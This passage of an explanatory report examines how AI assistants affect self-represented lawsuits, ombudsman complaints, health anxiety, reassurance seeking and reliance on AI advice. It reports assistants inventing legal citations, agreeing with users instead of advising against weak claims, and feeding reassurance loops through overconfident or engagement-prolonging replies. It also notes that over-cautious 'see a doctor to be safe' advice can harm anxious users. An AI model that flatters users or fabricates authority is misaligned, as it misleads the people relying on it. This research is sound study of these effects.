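Some of the extra lawsuits may be ones that people would otherwise have brought through a lawyer. By Cohen-Sasson's count, self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, and lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. If people filed all 1,017 of those cases themselves instead, they would make up 45% of the increase, and the other 55% would be new. But nobody knows how many cases lawyers would have filed without AI.

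At least some people sue alone because no lawyer will take their case. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software manager who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none would take the cases. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints, and he has since partly defeated one university's attempt to have a case dismissed.

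The work these cases create has grown faster than the number of cases. Courts log each motion, reply, order and hearing as a docket entry. By mid-2025, self-represented cases in the 54 courts with full records produced 158% more entries in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have grown by about 87%. Entries also rose by 23% in cases where people had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Docket entries are only a rough measure of work, because a one-line scheduling order counts as much as a hundred-page motion.

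### AI text in the complaints

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram found AI text in 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The last figure represents 36 of the 200 complaints, so the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 24%.

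The older complaints served as a check on the detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which was almost certainly a false alarm because almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write a complaint before late 2022. This check can't measure how much AI text Pangram misses, especially when someone has rewritten a draft. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers, and has too few by self-represented people because it came from a public archive that depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

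Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints about civil rights and a mixed group of other federal laws. The study identified AI-like writing by combining three features: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Some people write this way without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that looked AI-written before ChatGPT existed. The remaining share was 13.9% for complaints written without a court form and 4.3% for those written on one.

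AI text may be more common in state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

### AI or hard times

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone in the country got access to chatbots at the same time, so the only possible comparison is with earlier years. Anything else that changed after 2022 could have contributed to the rise.

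Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship explains the rise at least as well. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Cases in the simple half, such as foreclosures, also tend to involve poorer people than patent cases do. The response adds that federal agencies pulled back from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring their own cases.

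Some of the evidence counts against hardship as the main cause. Lawsuits by creditors would add self-represented defendants, but the number of those defendants fell. Hardship could also lead people to sue, for example to fight a foreclosure, but then a larger share of plaintiffs would probably ask the court to waive its $405 filing fee. Cohen-Sasson found that the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If those rates are applied to the quarterly totals, people who paid the fee account for about three-quarters of the increase. This test is imperfect because many people in financial trouble may not seek or get a waiver.

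The retreat of federal enforcement can't explain the rise in 2024, because the present administration had not yet taken office. It might explain part of the much larger rise in 2025, which accounts for more than half of the total increase over the old average.

Georgetown Law also points out that self-represented filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy use two databases. In the one that gives higher shares, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, then returned to 14.1% in 2022. The early rise therefore looks like a recovery from the pandemic, but by 2025 the share had reached 19.9%.

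The last recession is a disputed precedent because sources disagree about whether self-representation grew. According to Georgetown Law, self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a research and support organisation for courts, told Law360 Pulse that they rose nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found the self-represented share stable throughout.

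Georgetown Law's doubts about AI detectors are only partly justified. It objects that the published test of Pangram used no legal text, but the 800 older complaints are legal text. It also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented people. Its warning that detectors can mistake the writing of non-native speakers for AI is harder to dismiss, since a sample weighted towards lawyers would contain few such writers.

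Visible AI text is also too rare to explain the whole rise. Across both kinds of complaint in Cohen-Sasson's sample, the share that looks AI-written rose by 9.8 percentage points. About 35% of all self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release are above the old average. If the sample is typical, AI-written complaints would make up less than a third of that excess, even if every one were a new lawsuit. The rest could come from hardship, or from people who learnt from an assistant that they could sue and then wrote the complaint themselves.

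A trial could help decide between the explanations. Legal aid offices turn many people away, and researchers could offer a random half of them training and a good AI legal assistant, then count how many in each half go to court. Some people in the other half would use a free chatbot anyway, which would make the effect look smaller. Comparing counties would be cheaper. If hardship is the main cause, lawsuits should have risen most where loan defaults did, even in places where few people use AI. The increase should instead be largest where people adopted AI fastest if AI is the main cause, even where household finances held up. Researchers could test the political explanation by comparing types of case that federal agencies stopped pursuing with types they never pursued.

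### What happened to the cases

Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days, so that recent cases had as long to finish as older ones. Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% after. One would expect this share to rise if easy drafting mainly brought in weak claims. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. Because there were more cases, settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900.

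Cohen-Sasson found worse results for complaints that read like AI, again looking only at those written without a court form.

| Outcome | Reads like AI (%) | Other complaints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8 | 39.0 |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4 | 8.4 |

The win rates come from about 3 wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333, so the difference means little. The gap in dismissals is clearer, but part of it may be due to timing. Complaints that read like AI writing became more common each year, so on average those cases had less time to finish. The ones that had already ended were disproportionately short cases, often because a judge dismissed them.

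Complaints that read like AI writing also cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 for the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that an assistant makes a complaint look more legal without supplying the specific facts that federal judges want. The effort of drafting a complaint may also have once discouraged people with weak claims. A lawyer might have advised them not to sue, whereas assistants tend to agree with their users. The study can't separate these explanations.

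The two sets of results are compatible. If 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

The fairly stable outcomes suggest that the cost of drafting had kept out both good and bad claims, much as charging patients in the RAND experiment reduced both useful and unnecessary medical care. But courts dismissed most self-represented cases even before AI, so new claims can be as good as earlier ones and still mostly fail.

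Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden on the courts, because their cases have not become clearly weaker and companies also use AI to file debt suits in bulk. That is a fair objection to blaming them, but judges have to read strong complaints as well as weak ones, and they can't hire more judges when the number of complaints doubles.

### Complaint bodies

Suing is still more expensive and slower than writing to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies or companies. Many ombudsmen charge nothing and accept a plain description of the problem. Once an assistant has found the right office and drafted the letter, there is little advice left to pay for.

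The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. Inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. The office opened about 6 more inquiries for every hundred additional complaints, compared with 18 inquiries per hundred complaints in 2024. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports a staff of around 75, so a shortage of investigators may partly explain why inquiries rose less than complaints.

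The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* counts 2,249 complaints about matters the office has no power to investigate, 62% more than in 2024. That rise accounts for about 70% of the total increase in complaints. Some of these complaints were part of mass campaigns, such as one about Romania's annulled presidential election, and may have had nothing to do with AI. In October the office stopped registering emailed complaints and began directing people to an online form. The share of complaints outside its powers then fell from about 67% to 47%, although some of that fall may reflect emails it no longer counts.

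Other complaint bodies have linked rising complaint numbers to AI, though the strength of their evidence varies. The figures below for the EU's data protection watchdog come from Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, and the Australian figures come from Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* uses three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK bodies, obtained through freedom of information requests.

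| Complaint body | Change in complaints | Evidence that AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | Up 54% in 2025 | The office's own impression |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 in 2024, 2,725 in 2025 | The Supervisor's own impression |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | Up 23% in early 2026, to over 30,000 in a quarter | A spokesperson's remark that AI use is growing |
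| A dozen UK bodies | Broadly up over three years | Talk within the sector |

None of this evidence shows how many complaints people would have made without AI. Rosenbaum thinks it would be surprising if chatbots played no part, but calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. He notes that people may also have become more willing to complain, or have more to complain about. One episode in the figures shows that convenience affects when people complain. When the UK's Pensions Ombudsman lost its online form in 2023, complaints piled up and then arrived in a rush once the form returned.

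An assistant can also create a dispute when its answer differs from the official one. Belgium's Pensions Ombudsman traced some complaints in 2025 to people who had asked an AI tool about their pension and then doubted the pension service when the service gave a different answer, according to European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, told a regulator's review that AI can help people organise a complaint, correct their writing or overcome a language barrier. It said clear submissions make cases quicker to resolve, but other AI-written submissions are long and incoherent, or cite laws and past decisions that don't exist. People who rely heavily on AI also sometimes become more entrenched and demand a final ruling when an informal settlement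 might have been enough.

From a small early sample, the service estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. The estimate doesn't show how many of those people would have replied without AI. Some of the longest replies come from firms that represent consumers in return for up to 30% of any award. A few of these firms have sent about 200 pages in response to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. At two minutes a page, a caseworker needs nearly seven hours to read such a reply.

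### Two filings in the flood

The filings often described as a flood have little in common. One example is a lawsuit over a delayed immigration application. Some applicants in the United States wait two years or more for a routine decision, and they can ask a federal court to order the immigration agency to decide either way. Online groups began sharing instructions for doing this in Vermont, which has a small, fast court. One widely read guide told applicants to have Microsoft Copilot write the first draft and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Self-represented cases in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024.

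Shah and Levy call these legitimate individual cases because each person has a real application and a specific complaint about the delay. Most would probably never have sued at a lawyer's full price. The suits take up the court's time, but deciding the applications isn't extra work for the agency, which already owed these people a decision. Other applicants may still wait longer if the agency has a fixed number of staff and deals first with people who sue.

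Suppose a tenant wants her landlord to return a $2,000 deposit. She spends one evening with her AI assistant, which writes a 60-page complaint citing 40 court decisions, ten of which don't exist. If checking each citation takes ten minutes, the landlord's lawyer spends almost seven hours on them. At $300 an hour, that costs the landlord as much as the deposit, and a court clerk may have to repeat the work.

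*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that courts have begun to see invented citations and confident misstatements of the law in filings from people who represent themselves. Lawyers for companies that collect mortgage payments describe the same problem in Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026). Mach's *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (2026) reports a British Columbia appeal judge's warning that a court's attention has limits.

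But the tenant may well be owed her deposit, so a judge who saves time by throwing out her complaint for its length and false citations may deny her that money. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about an opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer. An AI assistant could instead have written the tenant a single page listing when she paid the deposit, when she moved out and what the landlord has refused to return, which would take a few minutes to read.

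## Health anxiety, escalation and repeated reassurance

Some of the hidden harm from asking falls on the person who asks. Suppose a dermatologist has told the woman with the mole that it is harmless. Two nights later she wonders whether the dermatologist looked closely enough, so she asks her assistant. It gives a sensible answer and she feels better. An hour later the doubt returns, and she asks again.

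*Health anxiety* is worry about having or getting a serious illness that is out of proportion to the evidence. It ranges from an occasional night of worry to a disorder that doctors used to call hypochondria. *Cyberchondria* is repeated or excessive online health searching that increases distress. *Escalation* is moving from a common symptom to a rare and serious illness within one search or conversation. *Reassurance seeking* is asking again for comfort about a fear that someone has already addressed, which brings relief that soon fades.

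Health anxiety is a feeling, while the other three terms describe behavior. On the night she found the mole, the woman might have gone from "dark mole" to melanoma survival rates in ten minutes. That would be escalation, which happens within one session, even if she was only curious and never returned to the subject. Her questions after the appointment are reassurance seeking, even if no answer mentions anything worse than a harmless mole. This behavior usually becomes visible only across many sessions.

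### Measuring cyberchondria

Most researchers measure cyberchondria with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, a questionnaire from 2014. It has 33 items in five groups, which cover excessive searching, compulsive searching, distress, reassurance seeking and mistrust of medical professionals (Powell and Calderon-Smith, 2026, *Trends in the Implementation of the Cyberchondria Severity Scale*). Researchers disagree about whether mistrust belongs in the scale, since someone can distrust doctors without searching compulsively. A 12-item version from 2019 leaves it out.

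Some researchers keep the mistrust items because a person who doesn't trust doctors has one less way to settle a worry. Of 117 studies that Powell and Calderon-Smith examined, 42 used the full scale, 38 used the short one and nearly all the rest used another version. Two studies that report cyberchondria scores may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

Cyberchondria scores are also poor evidence about causes. *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life* (Yang and Xu, 2025) reviewed 87 studies, all of which measured people at a single point in time. In 55 of them, people with higher scores were more anxious. Searching may make people anxious, anxious people may search more, or both. Part of the correlation also arises because the scale includes questions about distress.

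Being good at finding and using health information online doesn't seem to protect people from cyberchondria. Six of the studies found that people with better skills had higher cyberchondria scores, and one found no relationship.

Older measures may also miss what people do with an assistant. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that clinicians still rely on measures developed for an earlier internet, such as total screen time. Total screen time doesn't distinguish an hour spent asking one question twenty times from an hour spent reading recipes.

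### From a headache to a brain tumour

The best-known study of escalation is White and Horvitz's *Cyberchondria* (2009), which uses "cyberchondria" to mean escalation itself rather than a lasting habit. White and Horvitz began by examining what people were likely to find online. For each of three common symptoms, they counted how often web pages mentioned each of three possible causes, two usually harmless and one serious, and turned the counts into shares. They did this for a large random sample of web pages, the top 100 results from Microsoft's search engine, and the top 100 results from the medical site MSN Health and Fitness.

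| Symptom and its serious cause | Random web pages | Web search results | Medical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Muscle twitches: ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

In the search results for headache, brain tumours had a share of 0.26, the same as caffeine withdrawal, and tension had 0.48. Someone who read these shares as probabilities would think a brain tumour was as likely a cause as caffeine withdrawal. The yearly incidence of brain tumours in the United States was 0.000116, or roughly 1 in 10,000. Their share of the search results was about 2,200 times that figure.

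That ratio exaggerates the error, because the two numbers measure different things. The 0.26 is a share of mentions, and a page can mention brain tumours to say they are unlikely. The incidence rate covers the whole population, including people without headaches. White and Horvitz give the same warning about their rates for muscle twitches and chest pain.

Even a generous correction leaves a large gap. Out of 10,000 people, about 1.16 develop a brain tumour in a year. If only 1,000 of them looked up a headache that year, and everyone with a tumour was among them, about 0.12% of those 1,000 would have a tumour. The figure of 0.26, or 26%, is more than 200 times as high.

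White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who had looked up health information. About 78% had at some point taken the order of the results as a sign of how likely each illness was, and 24% did so often or always. White and Horvitz also worried that search engines could make the problem worse by learning from clicks. If frightened people who search for headaches click on pages about brain tumours, the engine may rank those pages higher in later searches for headaches.

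### How often searches escalated

White and Horvitz then studied searches in 11 months of records from people who had let a Microsoft browser toolbar log their activity. They found 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms, such as headache, fatigue or a rash. These people had 11,158 sessions that included a symptom search, where a session ended after 30 minutes without activity.

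In 5.3% of those sessions, the person then searched for a serious illness linked to the symptom or added a word such as "severe". In 7.4%, the person searched for a common explanation instead. The software detected neither in the other 87.3%.

The 5.3% is a minimum, because the software recognised only certain pairs of symptom and illness and did not, for example, link a rash to meningitis. When White and Horvitz checked 250 of the apparently unchanged sessions by hand, about 31% included a serious illness. They calculate that this would raise the escalation rate to about 33%. But in nearly half of the sessions that the software had missed, the illness came before the symptom or in the same query, so the person may have already feared the illness before searching. Without those sessions, the rate would be about 20%.

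People who escalated reached the serious illness quickly, on average 133 seconds and 2.3 queries after entering the symptom. Some people were more prone to escalate than others. Of the 700 people who moved on to a serious or a common explanation, 230 escalated and 491 turned to a common explanation, but only 21 did both. The 230 had about 2.6 escalating sessions each.

The logs record what people typed, not how they felt. Someone might look up brain tumours out of curiosity, or because a neighbour has one. In the survey, 38% said searching for health information had made them more anxious, although only 3.5% considered themselves hypochondriacs. Only one in ten of the employees White and Horvitz invited took part, and people who had had a frightening search may have been more willing to answer.

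Escalation is sometimes justified. White and Horvitz point out that considering an unlikely illness can be rational when a late diagnosis would be harmful. The student in the Bean trial, whose sudden headache might be a bleed around the brain, should escalate.

### How long the concern lasted

About 13.5% of the 8,732 people returned in a later session to a symptom or condition they had already looked up. They made 2,542 such returns, of which 580 were for serious illnesses, and 65% of those were for cancer. Searches for a serious illness were 19 days apart on average, compared with 11 days for a common explanation.

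Health concerns also interrupted other activities. White and Horvitz counted 885 sessions in which someone began with an unrelated search and then returned to an earlier health concern. These sessions involved 480 people, more than twice the number who had escalated, because the count also includes returns to symptoms and common explanations. The interruptions were a small nuisance for most people. They affected more than 15% of sessions for fewer than 20 people.

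White and Horvitz's 2012 follow-up, *Studies of the Onset & Persistence of Medical Concerns in Search Logs*, covered about 170,000 people who had visited at least one health page in early 2011. After first searching for a condition, 30.3% of people later broke off other searching to look it up again. This is much higher than the 5.5% in the earlier study, but the follow-up counted any condition, including harmless ones, and did not require an escalation. The share of online time that people spent on medical pages rose to about three and a half times its previous level after the first search. Some of them had probably just received a diagnosis, so it was reasonable for them to read about it for weeks.

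### How an average of zero can hide harm

The two search studies described earlier, by Levine and Mehrotra and by Martin and colleagues, found no average rise in anxiety after people looked up symptoms, but 38% of people in the survey said that searching had made them more anxious. Both findings can be true because people can react in opposite ways. A 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues found that people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites this result, along with a 2024 study in which more than half the users of a symptom checker scored above a clinical cutoff for health anxiety.

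Suppose searching raises anxiety by 4 points in people already anxious about their health and lowers it by 1 point in everyone else.

| Group of 100 people | Already anxious | Others | Average change in anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Users of a symptom checker | 50 | 50 | +1.5 |

A trial that recruited from the general public would show no average effect on anxiety, although 20 in every 100 people had become clearly worse. Among people who use the symptom checker, average anxiety would rise. It would rise further if the study averaged over consultations instead of people, since anxious users probably check more often.

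The 2016 comparison was between different kinds of people, so it can't establish that searching caused the difference. Anxious people might search at worse moments. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat an average of zero as evidence that searching is safe for everyone.

### The reassurance loop

Reassurance seeking can continue even when every answer is calm and correct. In the case of the mole, the loop goes like this:

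1. The woman feels a doubt. The dermatologist may have missed something.
2. She asks whether a mole like hers could be dangerous.
3. The answer is reassuring, and her anxiety drops within seconds.
4. The relief fades. The answer was about moles in general, or she forgot to mention that hers itches, so the doubt returns and she asks again.

The relief in the third step keeps the loop going. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026) summarises the psychological research on why. Quick relief rewards asking. The woman also credits the answer with making her safe, so she never finds out that the fear would have faded without it. Over time she may need more reassurance to get the same relief. She lacks the ability to tolerate a small remaining doubt, and another fact about moles doesn't give her that ability.

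This loop is a central feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to do things to reduce the distress those thoughts cause. It also occurs in health anxiety and other anxiety disorders. Therapists usually help patients seek less reassurance and wait for the anxiety to subside.

People who are asked for the same reassurance repeatedly often stop giving it. Interviewed by Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, the Stanford psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude gives the example of someone who keeps asking a partner whether the stove is off. After three or four times, the partner stops answering, and the exchange becomes awkward for both of them. Asking an AI assistant the same question again causes no awkwardness and tires nobody.

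In the simple model's terms, the consultation cost, *c*, used to rise each time someone repeated a question, but with an assistant it stays close to zero. If each answer brings twelve minutes of relief, a partner who answers four times provides 48 minutes. The person then has to sit with the doubt and may discover that it passes. An assistant can give five answers an hour, enough for continuous relief, until the person falls asleep.

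Friends and relatives don't always stop giving reassurance, though. Some families go along with a person's compulsions, for example by answering the same question every evening. Therapists call this accommodation, and it tends to make OCD worse. An assistant removes a useful limit only for people whose friends and relatives would have stopped answering.

### What clinicians and users have reported

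Golden and Aboujaoude proposed in 2026 that general-purpose chatbots can prolong OCD and anxiety disorders. They suggest that each conversation lets the person avoid an uncomfortable doubt, which prevents them from learning to tolerate it. They base this on clinical observation and early research, and did not measure how often it happens.

Aboujaoude told Hepburn about one such patient, a business traveller who used to spend three to four hours planning each trip because he had to find the best route, connection and price. Since he began using chatbots, planning has taken 10 to 12 hours. A travel agent would presumably have lost patience, but a chatbot can always suggest another option to compare. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots cause anxiety in some people who had none before, and is now studying this.

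Other clinicians describe the same loop. In *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy*, Saini and Bailen (2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, write about people who ask repeatedly about a symptom and get a calm, plausible answer every time. They consider this much more common than the cases of delusion and suicide that have received most of the attention. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes in detail one patient who used AI for far more than convenience, including for reassurance.

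Journalists have found people outside clinics with similar experiences. *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral* (Lazarro, 2026) describes George Mallon, a 46-year-old in Liverpool whose routine blood test suggested he might have blood cancer. While he waited for further tests, he spent hours a day for nearly two weeks discussing the possible diagnosis with ChatGPT. He compared the experience to a "crazy Ferris wheel of emotion and fear".

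Mallon's fear began with a laboratory result, so it had some basis, and ChatGPT did not cause the two-week wait. But in the past, someone waiting that long had few people to ask, and most of them would have run out of things to say. The reporter had also had a period of health anxiety and later tried asking ChatGPT about a few minor problems. The Atlantic's article says that seeking reassurance this way contradicted everything the reporter had learnt in therapy.

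*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analyses the largest collection of users' own accounts, 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 35 posts, people described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of using it to cheat. In 31, they described using AI as part of a compulsion, mostly to seek reassurance, confess something or have AI make a decision for them.

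In some of these posts, ChatGPT replaced friends or Google. One person now took their questions to ChatGPT instead of friends, and thought the friends believed the OCD had improved because the questions had stopped. Another found it harder to stop asking ChatGPT than to stop using Google, because ChatGPT could address the exact details of each fear. A few posts describe contrary experiences, including one person who said that reassurance from AI always ended the spiral and another who said that ChatGPT had begun refusing to give any.

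None of these accounts can show how common the problem is. Clinicians meet people who have sought treatment, and Barkhuff searched an OCD forum for posts that mentioned AI, so people whose AI use caused no trouble had little reason to appear in either group. Barkhuff also sorted the posts alone and calls the study exploratory.

To find out whether assistants make people more anxious, researchers have to follow the same people over time. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that did this with Chinese adolescents. Those who were anxious or depressed were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that anxiety draws people to AI more than AI makes them anxious. However, dependence on AI covers much more than asking for reassurance, and a smaller group may again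 have got worse without it showing in the average.

### How models answer people who want reassurance

Wang collected 360 Reddit posts in which people sought reassurance about their health, relationships, decisions and other worries, and gave each post to four models. GPT-5.4 then scored all 1,440 replies, including its own. The table shows the percentage of replies with each feature.

| Feature of the reply | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
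|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds more certain than it should | 82 | 68 | 98 | 96 |
| Tells the person what to think or do | 78 | 61 | 99 | 93 |
| Keeps the person discussing the worry | 91 | 69 | 3 | 1 |
| Admits uncertainty or limits | 53 | 38 | 17 | 24 |
| Points out the reassurance seeking | 20 | 38 | 19 | 23 |

All four models usually gave people the certainty they had asked for. Qwen and Gemma tended to give a definite answer immediately, while GPT-5.4 and Claude were less categorical but often invited further discussion. Either approach could keep people seeking reassurance, by providing quick relief or by giving them a reason to continue the conversation.

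The first row probably overstates the problem. In one post, a 21-year-old terrified of ALS wanted reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly replied that it couldn't, but the scoring marked the reply as excessively certain. A firm, correct answer may also be what someone needs the first time but harmful the tenth time, and the test can't distinguish the two because each model answered each post only once.

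Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. A language model played users who had one of five psychological problems, including OCD, psychosis and depression, and who wanted one of six things from the conversation. These simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model rated how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was.

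Weilnhammer and colleagues use a person with OCD who keeps seeking reassurance as one example of a harmful loop. Yet the chatbots' behaviour was rated least concerning with simulated users who had OCD and with those who mainly wanted reassurance, and most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania. Comforting someone about germs may indeed be less alarming than agreeing that their neighbours are spying on them. But the loop may also take days or weeks to do harm, and a ten-turn conversation is too short to capture that.

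Newer chatbots generally did better, apart from the Grok models. The University of Oxford notes that the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. It also reports that replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made later replies safer.

Researchers disagree about what a good reply is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test in which a teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment. She says reassurance helps her for about twelve minutes, and she wants company rather than solutions. The test rewards models for holding back advice. GPT-4.1 offered warm sympathy and scored 9.0, while the newer GPT-5 scored 4.5. Wang's scoring might have penalised the same warm reply for keeping her in a cycle of seeking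 reassurance.

### Whether an assistant frightens people less than a search

An assistant may well cause less escalation than a page of search results. In White and Horvitz's survey, 36% of the 198 people made more anxious by searching blamed pages that listed serious explanations with few or no harmless ones. An assistant can give someone with a headache the harmless explanations first, ask whether she has recently given up coffee, and tell her how rare brain tumours are at her age. In 2009, White and Horvitz recommended similar changes to search engines, such as displaying incidence rates above the results and asking users for more information.

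White and Horvitz's count of web pages offers some support. For the query "headache", brain tumours had a share of 0.26 in general search results and 0.00 on the medical site. What a worried person would read depended heavily on the source, though they did not measure how either set of pages made people feel.

AI answers are not always so balanced. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 study of two AI search tools, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. When people asked about the complications of a medical procedure, the tools identified rare complications as rare at most 5% of the time. An answer that omits this information can be accurate and still give the reader the same false impression as the search results for headache.

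Guo and colleagues argue that excessive caution does harm too. Advice to watch for further symptoms, or to see a doctor just to be safe, may suit most people but gives someone with health anxiety a new reason to check. They tested three chatbots on 21 questions drawn from the worries of people with current or past OCD. The test was small, and when two raters judged a sample of ten replies, they agreed no better than chance about which ones encouraged "what if" thinking. If people can't agree on which replies encourage it, developers will find it hard to train a model to avoid them.

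An assistant could therefore alarm an anxious person too much or comfort them too much, and a reply that reduces escalation may encourage them to keep seeking reassurance. Suppose someone has 100 search sessions about symptoms in a year, and 5.3% of them escalate. If an assistant cuts that rate to 2% but is so easy to ask that the number of sessions triples, escalations rise from 5.3 to 6 a year. The person also has 200 more chances to seek reassurance.

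None of the studies above randomly assigned people with health anxiety to use an assistant or a search engine and then measured their anxiety. A fair comparison would need to last weeks, because people using an assistant might be less anxious than those using a search engine on the first evening but more anxious by the end of the month. It should also report results separately for people who were anxious at the start.

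An assistant can sometimes interrupt the loop of checking and reassurance. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is one person's account of using ChatGPT over three years of panic attacks. In one episode, the person felt dizzy, had a blood pressure reading of 150/90 and feared sudden death. ChatGPT first explained that the reading alone was not an emergency and asked about warning signs. The person kept measuring, more than 30 times in half an hour, until the reading fell to 125/79. By then, instead of only offering comfort, ChatGPT had said that the monitor was becoming a way to confirm safety, told the person to stop measuring, and listed symptoms that would need urgent care.

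## When relying on an assistant becomes a problem

*Reliance* means acting on an adviser's answer, or turning to the adviser, instead of using one's own judgment or another source. People often confuse it with frequent use, trust, habit or dependence. Asking an assistant thirty questions a day may be reasonable, and someone who asks only one a year may still come to serious harm by acting on a bad answer.

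People can use an assistant often without relying on it much, like a novelist who asks for forty synonyms a day and rejects most of them. They can also rely on an assistant without trusting it, which would mean believing its answers are good. A patient with no doctor may follow a chatbot's advice because she has nothing better. Use is a habit when people ask without really deciding to, such as by opening the assistant whenever an email needs a reply. Someone is dependent if losing the assistant would distress them or leave them unable to manage.

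### Three tests of bad reliance

Relying on an assistant can be bad because its answers aren't good enough to justify the trust. Whether they are depends on how good they are for the questions a person asks, given what she tells the assistant, compared with what she would otherwise have done. The Bean trial showed that a model's score on written cases isn't enough to judge this.

Relying on an assistant can also be bad because the person loses an ability they want to keep. Few people mind being unable to do long division by hand, so losing that ability wouldn't count. This test should also cover abilities that someone is trying to gain, such as algebra for a student who hasn't learnt it yet.

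Finally, the person might not endorse the habit if they saw clearly how often they ask, what they get from it and what they have stopped doing. Someone who asks every night whether a colleague was annoyed with them may get sensible answers and lose no skill, yet still wish they didn't ask.

If someone's reliance on an assistant fails one test, that is a reason to change how they use it, though the benefits may still outweigh the harm. The tests can also conflict. An assistant that deserves more trust may also erode more skill, because better answers give people less reason to practise without it.

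### Whether people follow personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, work or relationships, using one of eight versions of the chatbot, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies.

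Higher stakes did not make people much more careful. Over 60% followed advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. No other change to the chatbot's instructions made a reliable difference.

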